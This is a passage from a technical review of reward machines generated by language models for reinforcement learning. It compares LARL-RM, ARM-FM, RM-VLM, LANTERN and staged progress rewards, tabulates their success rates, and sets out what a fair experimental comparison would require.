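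Letting the solver ignore examples has another drawback. Suppose the agent can finish by visiting either A or B, and the penalty for adding a second arrow to the machine is larger than the penalty for ignoring half the examples. The solver may then alternate forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the number of traces needed for each switch grows exponentially. In their worked example, the solver reaches the hundredth machine after more than two billion traces.

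Prob-IRM still requires certainty about whether each episode succeeded. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* learns from an expert's behaviour, without rewards or event labels. If the expert acts differently in the same square after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. A solver uses many such pairs to infer both the states and the labelling function.

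On a 4 by 4 grid where the expert patrols four rooms in order, this recovered the correct structure, apart from the names of states and events. Using every pair of histories up to nine steps long produced 414 million constraints and took about two hours. An active version, which chose pairs on which the remaining candidate machines disagreed, needed 292,000 constraints and about an hour. Both versions require the environment's transition probabilities and the expert's exact action probabilities after each history. The expert must also perform the task correctly, because the inferred machine will reproduce any mistakes in the expert's behaviour.

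## How much generated machines speed up learning

Writing, checking and correcting a machine is worth the effort only if the agent then learns faster or learns a task it otherwise couldn't. Agents with machines have usually done better than agents without them, often by a wide margin. It is harder to tell how much of that margin comes from the machine itself, and whether a machine written by a language model works as well as one written by an expert.

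### How a machine saves samples

The simplest way a generated machine speeds up learning is by giving intermediate rewards. Suppose a task has four sub-goals in a row, and in each episode an untrained agent has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the first, and the same chance of reaching each later one once it has reached the one before. If the only reward is at the end, the agent has to reach all four by luck in the same episode. The probability of that is 0.1⁴, so the first reward takes about 10,000 episodes on average. If the machine gives a reward for each sub-goal, the agent finds the first after about ten episodes, learns to repeat it, and then finds each of the others after about ten more, for a total of about 40 episodes.

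This assumes that one success is enough to learn from. If the agent needs 50 successes at each stage, the total rises to about 2,000 episodes, still a fifth of what the other agent needs to get its first reward. The speedup also depends heavily on task length. With two sub-goals, the original figures would be 100 and 20 episodes.

Rewards on transitions do little to speed up learning if the agent rarely triggers a transition. A robot arm that moves at random may almost never pick up a block, so a reward for picking it up is nearly as sparse as a reward for the whole task. Li and colleagues call this propositional sparsity, and they added rewards for getting closer to each event to address it.

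A machine also gives the agent a memory, which tasks like fetching coffee require. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can in principle learn what to remember, but only from the rewards.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured how much memory matters when a vision-language model estimates progress. They showed Gemma-4-31B shuffled frames from 200 perfect runs of the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", and compared the order of its estimates with the true order of the frames, where a score of 1 means complete agreement. Gemma scored 0.54 on the full runs and 0.99 when they split each run at the first sub-goal, as a machine would. For "reach a red object or a triangle", which requires no memory, splitting made almost no difference (0.93 and 0.94). Part of the 0.99 comes automatically from knowing which half of the run a frame belongs to, which is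 the information a machine state stores. If the two halves are equally long, this alone gives a score of about 0.75, even with random guesses within each half.

### Using one step to update every machine state

An agent can keep a separate set of value estimates for each machine state, so the step down from (4, 5) to the office has one value without coffee and another with it. This method is slow on its own, because an agent that has learned the way to the office with coffee still has to learn it again without coffee.

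Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced with reward machines in 2018 and which LARL-RM uses, avoids most of this repetition. After a step from s to s′ with action a, the algorithm computes the label σ and then updates the estimates of every machine state u, including those the machine wasn't in:

Q_u(s, a) ← Q_u(s, a) + α[ρ(u, σ) + γ max Q_u′(s′, a′) − Q_u(s, a)], where u′ = δ(u, σ)

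Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the next action a′. If u′ is a terminal state, the maximum term is zero. If the agent walks from (4, 5) to the office without coffee, it updates "no coffee yet" with a reward of 0 and "coffee in hand" with a reward of 1. With a ten-state machine, the agent makes ten updates from one step in the environment.

This method works well in the coffee task because the environment state doesn't show whether the agent has coffee. It would hardly help in DoorKey, where the environment state already includes the key. Updating the "key in hand" machine state with a step taken without a key teaches the agent about a combination it will almost never encounter. ARM-FM doesn't use this method and stores each step only with the machine state at the time.

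ARM-FM instead shares experience through a single network that receives the observation and an embedding (a numerical encoding) of the current machine state's description. "Pick up a blue key" and "Pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so whatever the agent learns about fetching blue keys also affects how it fetches red ones. Separate tables of values can't do this because they identify machine states only by name.

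### LARL-RM's 30 per cent

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that LARL-RM speeds up convergence by 30%. They tested it on their two small driving tasks, using automata from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and averaged the results over five runs. The 30% is best read as a rough estimate, because it summarises learning curves and they don't specify a reward level at which to compare them.

The comparison agent ran the same algorithm without the language model's automaton and inferred its reward machine from the rewards alone. The 30% therefore measures how much a generated automaton helps an agent that can already learn a reward machine. The automaton gives no intermediate rewards. It probably helps by ruling out wrong machines early, so the agent restarts less often. The task had only two intersections to reach, which left little room for a larger gain.

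### ARM-FM against agents without machines

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested much harder tasks and ran each experiment three times. Their agents used standard learning algorithms: DQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network) in MiniGrid, PPO in Craftium and SAC in Meta-World.

| Environment | Compared with | Result with the generated machine |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, several grid sizes | plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus, a language model acting directly | higher reward at every size, on fixed and random layouts |
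| UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup, KeyCorridor | the same three | near-perfect reward, while the others made no progress |
| Craftium | plain PPO | mines the diamond consistently, while plain PPO makes minimal progress |
| Meta-World, five tasks | SAC with a sparse reward | higher success on most tasks |

The curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations it failed to predict. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried three such bonuses on DoorKey and kept the strongest. The language model that acted directly received no training and used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The researchers also used the image-and-text model CLIP to reward an agent according to how well an image of the grid matched a sentence describing the goal, but this agent made no progress on any task.

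Most of the results are plotted as curves, so there are few exact numbers. On DoorKey, performance levelled off after about 300,000 steps, and training for 10 million steps changed little. On the three harder MiniGrid tasks, the other agents never learned, so there is no meaningful ratio of learning speeds. The four-sub-goal calculation predicts this kind of result, since an agent has to perform a long sequence of correct actions before it receives any reward from the environment.

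These experiments show that the generated machines help a great deal when the alternative is a sparse reward. They don't show that the machine has to be an automaton, or that a language model has to write it. Unlike a curiosity bonus, which contains no information about the task, the machine contains a plan for solving it. The labelling functions also read the simulator's memory, and in DoorKey one of them scans the whole grid for an open door. A short handwritten program that gave one reward for the key and one for the door might have done equally well.

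That comparison was readily available in Meta-World, which comes with a handwritten reward that guides the robot at every step. Creus Castanyer and colleagues replaced this reward with a sparse one for their tests. The robot results were also the weakest, which fits with propositional sparsity. Adding a curiosity bonus to the machine's rewards improved performance on most of the tasks, presumably because it helped the robot trigger the first events.

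### Separating the rewards from the descriptions

ARM-FM gives the agent both intermediate rewards and a description of the current sub-task. To find out which of them matters, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one agent on 1, 3, 5 or 10 XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once:

- With neither, the agent failed to generalise as the number of tasks grew.
- With only the descriptions, it learned a little, but performance fell quickly as they added tasks.
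- With only the rewards, it could learn several tasks but struggled, because it didn't know which sub-goal was active.
- With both, it kept a high success rate even on ten tasks.

This experiment is the most informative in the paper because it rules out extra information as the main reason for the gains. The descriptions come from the machine state, which the labelling functions compute from the simulator's memory, so they give the agent information it might not otherwise have. The agent with only the descriptions had this information too, but it did not do well. However, the experiment covers only ten of the thousand tasks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues generated, and all ten are small grid puzzles.

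They also tested whether an agent could solve a new task without more training. They trained it on tasks A and B, then gave it a generated machine for task C, which combined familiar sub-goals such as picking up a blue key and standing to the right of a blue pyramid. The agent solved C. It had never seen the whole sequence, but at each stage it received a description close to one from its training. This demonstration shows that such transfer is possible, but the paper gives no success rate over many new tasks.

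In *LANTERN*, Alinejad and colleagues also tested transfer. They trained agents on small grid tasks and used the similarity between state descriptions to carry knowledge over to two larger tasks. One was the dungeon quest, and in the other the agent gathers wood, makes products and delivers them. Over five runs, the agents ended with 38% and 32% more reward than agents without transfer. The agents without transfer also had the generated automaton, so these gains measure the effect of transfer, not the value of the automaton. The paper gives the improvement in sample efficiency as 40–60% in the abstract but 35–58% in the discussion.

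### RM-VLM on twelve tasks

Parac, Ardon and colleagues give the most complete set of numbers. Their agents learned from recordings, without taking new steps to train. They compared RM-VLM with three methods that have no machine. Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the recordings. Generative Value Learning rewards the agent according to Gemma's estimate of progress on the whole task. Success detection gives a reward when Gemma judges that the whole task is complete. These are the average success rates over five runs, each tested on 200 new episodes:

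| Task | Behaviour cloning | Progress estimates | Success detection | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: three triangles in order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: the same, repeatedly | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: six objects in order of colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| GeoGrid: three colours, no triangles | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
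| Robot: close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Robot: cube in drawer, window open | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| MiniWorld: three boxes in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld: six objects in order of colour | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld: three balls, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| MiniWorld: ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

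For the repeating task, the figure is the number of completed cycles as a share of the number an ideal agent would complete. RM-VLM did best on every task. In GeoGrid and MiniWorld, the other methods had a recurrent network to help them remember which objects the agent had visited, but this evidently helped less than a machine did. Agents with perfect labels did no better than RM-VLM in MiniWorld, so its failures there must come mainly from the learning algorithm.

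Memory can't explain the gap in the robot scenes, because a single image shows which sub-goals are complete. For "cube in drawer", the automaton may not explain much of it either. Agents with naive tracking succeeded 84% of the time on this task, using a machine without the extra states for unlocking the drawer. Such a machine presumably needs only one arrow, for the cube being in the drawer, so it gives nearly the same reward that success detection should. The gap between 84% and success detection's 2% is therefore probably due to how well Gemma answered the two questions. Asking about one simple event at a time is an advantage of the method, but it doesn't require an automaton.

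These agents trained with an expert's machines, so the table shows how much a good machine helps but doesn't measure the benefit of a generated one. The benefit may be similar, since 114 of Gemma's 120 machines were equivalent to the expert's. But equivalent machines can have different numbers of states, which would change the shaping rewards and the belief, so the results might not be identical.

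One set of recordings serves every task in an environment, because a program can run a new machine over the old labels and compute new rewards. For GeoGrid, 1,000 episodes with 46,890 steps were enough for all four tasks. QRM reuses experience in the same way, but across machine states instead of whole tasks. The saving is smaller than it looks, because Parac, Ardon and colleagues also tested each agent regularly during training and kept the best version. In the robot scenes, this took 50 tests of 50 episodes, or 2,500 episodes for each run, more than the 1,000 recordings that the agent learned from. All the methods had this advantage, but the tests would be expensive on a real robot.

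They also trained agents online in GeoGrid with PPO for 10 million steps. RM-VLM matched a version of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that had been trained on correct labels to detect events. This is unsurprising because RM-VLM's classifier made almost no mistakes in GeoGrid. Matching that version in the robot scenes would be a stronger result.

### Generated stages against generated reward code

None of these studies compared machines against reward code written by a language model, which is a strong alternative. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, *Eureka*'s generated rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and *Text2Reward*'s matched or beat expert rewards on most of its 17 tasks.

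*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison, using GPT-4o to divide robot tasks into stages. For each task, GPT-4o wrote a short description of every stage, a Python function that identifies the current stage, and another that measures overall progress Φ(s). The reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a bonus for finishing, and the agent also receives an embedding of the current stage's description.

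This is potential-based shaping over stages, not a reward machine, because the program computes the stage from the current state alone. It wouldn't work for the coffee task, where two identical states can belong to different stages. For a robot that has to grasp an object and then lift it, the current state is usually enough to determine the stage.

Zhang and colleagues ran five seeds on tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill, another robot simulator, with the same learning algorithm and settings for every method. They compared their reward with code from *Text2Reward*, the simulators' expert rewards, and ELLM, in which a language model suggests goals. Their method learned faster and reached higher success rates on nearly all the tasks. On two of the hardest, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods stayed below 15%.

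They then changed one part at a time:

- With the expert's reward in place of the staged one, performance fell to about the level of the expert's reward alone, so the descriptions didn't help by themselves.
- Without the descriptions, the agent learned more slowly but still did better than with *Text2Reward*'s code.
- With Φ(s) itself as the reward, success first rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. An agent that is paid for being nearly finished at every step can earn more by staying there than by finishing.

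For their comparison with ELLM, Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild it for robot tasks. Their version gives the agent the same stage descriptions and rewards it for completing a stage, much as ARM-FM does. It learned considerably more slowly than the version that rewarded progress within each stage. This suggests that on robot arms, rewarding transitions alone misses much of the possible gain in learning speed, although nobody has tested ARM-FM's own machines this way.

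### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would train agents on the same tasks under four conditions: the environment's reward alone, a handwritten machine, a generated machine, and reward code written by the same language model. Comparing the first two would show how much a good machine speeds up learning. Comparing the handwritten and generated machines would show how much of that benefit is lost when a language model writes the machine, and comparing the generated machine with the generated code would show whether the automaton itself helps.

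The reward code and the labelling functions should have access to the same simulator variables. If the agent with a machine observes the machine state, the agent with reward code should observe whatever progress variables the code stores. Otherwise, the test would mix the effect of a better reward with the effect of extra information.

Comparisons of learning speed should also include the work of producing the machine or reward. A person had to correct half of the machines that GPT-4o wrote for ARM-FM, and someone had to describe each simulator's interface. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that reward-code methods like *Eureka* need many full training runs to find a good reward, and the steps in those runs should count towards the total.

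Three runs per method are enough to show that one agent solves a task and another never does, but too few to establish smaller differences. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would still beat all three runs of the second one time in 20. With five runs each, this would happen one time in 252. The most useful measure of speed would be the number of training steps until the agent succeeds in, say, 90% of episodes. If a method never reaches that rate, the training limit could be reported as a lower bound on the number of steps.

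| Study | Handwritten machine | Generated reward code | Equal access to the simulator | Human help counted | Runs | Steps to a fixed success level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | 5 | no, 30% overall |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | no | no | no | yes, as a list of corrections | 3 | no, curves |
| Parac, Ardon and colleagues | yes, but no agent trained on a generated one | no | mostly | no | 5 | no, final success |
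| Alinejad and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | 5 | no, percentages |
| Zhang and colleagues | no, but expert reward code | yes | mostly | no | 5 | no, curves |

"Mostly" covers two cases. Parac, Ardon and colleagues gave every method the same images, but used some correct labels to estimate Gemma's error rates. Zhang and colleagues let every reward function read the simulator, but the agents trained with *Text2Reward*'s code or the expert's reward didn't observe the current stage.

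Parac, Ardon and colleagues are best placed to fill the most important gap. They already have expert machines, generated machines for the same twelve tasks, and labelled recordings, so they could train agents on the generated machines without collecting new data. A run takes between 2.5 and 8.5 GPU-hours, depending on the environment. Including the six malformed machines, or counting the retries needed to replace them, would show the practical effect of the language model's mistakes.
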